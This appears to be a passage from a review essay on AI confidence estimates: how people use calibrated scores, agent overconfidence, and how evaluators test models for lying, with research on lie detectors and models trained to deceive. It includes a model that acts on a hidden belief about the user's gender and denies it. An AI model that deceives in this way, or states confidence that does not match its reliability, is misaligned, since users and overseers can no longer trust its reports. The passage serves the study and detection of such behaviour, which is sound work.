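A reader can sometimes correct for a distorted confidence score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people can learn to do this, in which participants check an AI's answers to a visual task using its confidence scores. One group sees ordinary scores, and the others see scores that are too high, too low or reversed. The best cutoff for accepting an answer is 50% with ordinary scores, 75% with inflated ones and 25% with deflated ones. The average gap between the scores for right and wrong answers is the same in these three cases, so an inflated score is as informative as an ordinary one to someone who knows the pattern. But people can learn the pattern only if they find out which answers were right, and a patient who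 asks about one diagnosis usually doesn't.

An accurate confidence estimate may also have little effect on people's decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI systems answering questions together, and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. The quality of its explanation affected this substantially. A test of whether confidence reports help people therefore has to measure how people respond to them as well as how accurate they are.

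### An agent acting on its own estimate

When no person comes between a model's estimate and its action, the estimate has to be accurate and the action has to follow from it, but either condition can fail.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agent had less information. These differences were not always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs. A developer can therefore get a better estimate by changing the question, but has to check the estimates against finished tasks.

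Agents are also poor at predicting how much their conclusions depend on arbitrary choices. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual reruns was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it did not. Most estimates were between 30 and 70. An agent deciding whether a finding is solid enough to act on would do better to run the analysis several times.

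If a model's confidence estimate is sound but the model doesn't act on it, software can apply the decision rule instead. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested this on models that kept answering even when mistakes were heavily penalized. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect. The researchers then used software to compare each model's stated confidence with the threshold for answering.

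On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this rule improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of ten or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to almost zero. But every model still scored below zero, the score it would get by declining every question. The rule could not correct for overconfidence in the models' stated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 points. GPT-5 nano, which came closest to zero, stated only 51% on average, so the rule probably made it decline more questions than the other models.

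An agent therefore needs at least two checks before anyone lets it act on its own estimates. The first is to compare the estimates with outcomes. The second is to ask for the decision in a separate conversation, which tests whether the action follows from a stable estimate or only from a number the agent has just written down. If only the second check fails, applying the decision rule outside the agent may be enough, but if the first fails, doing so will make the agent consistently wrong. Varying the framing is also important, because the same stakes can appear as prices, deadlines or penalties, and the agent's threshold for acting should be the same for each.

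### An evaluator testing for lying

A common definition of lying is saying something one believes to be false. An evaluator testing whether a model lies therefore has to establish what the model believes, and usually does so by asking it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses one prompt that pressures the model to say something false and three that ask about the same claim directly, without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check whether the answers are consistent. If they aren't, the benchmark records that the model has "no belief" and doesn't count the statement under pressure as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly defines "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. It samples five answers to each question and drops any question on which the assistant is wrong.

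These definitions work best for settled facts in neutral conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the definitions become unclear when a prompt gives the model a persona that asserts something else. The persona may make the model lie, may change what it believes, or may only be a role it plays without meaning to deceive.

To test a detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of asking the model questions, researchers need models that they already know to be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that this is partly circular, because proving that a model holds a contrary belief is itself a form of lie detection. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

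Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models. One acts on a hidden belief that the user is female, for example by choosing feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The belief appears openly in its written reasoning, which is how the researchers verified it. On these models, three detectors that use internal activity or token probabilities had median accuracies of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning contained the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although the detectors may help as one tool among several.

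It is harder to tell whether pressure has changed a model's report when the report is a probability. Suppose a model gives a drug a 40% chance of side effects in neutral conversations and 30% when the prompt says that its employer sells the drug. If its answers vary by ten points anyway, a single pair like this doesn't show that the prompt had an effect. A steady difference over many calls would show that it did, but the model might have been responding to the incentive or treating the employer's decision to sell the drug as evidence that it is safe. Testing a prompt with the same information but no incentive would help to separate these explanations.

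An evaluator also cannot treat a gap between a model's report and its decision as a lie. Noise, unstated preferences and an inability to randomise all produce gaps in a model that is hiding nothing, and a careful deceiver would leave none. For this use, the first premise of the argument for distrust is close to right, because the evaluator wants to know what governs the model and has no independent record of it. The evaluator can still establish whether the stated risk is reliably lower when the model has a reason to reassure the user. If it is, the user is getting a worse estimate, whether or not the model believes it.
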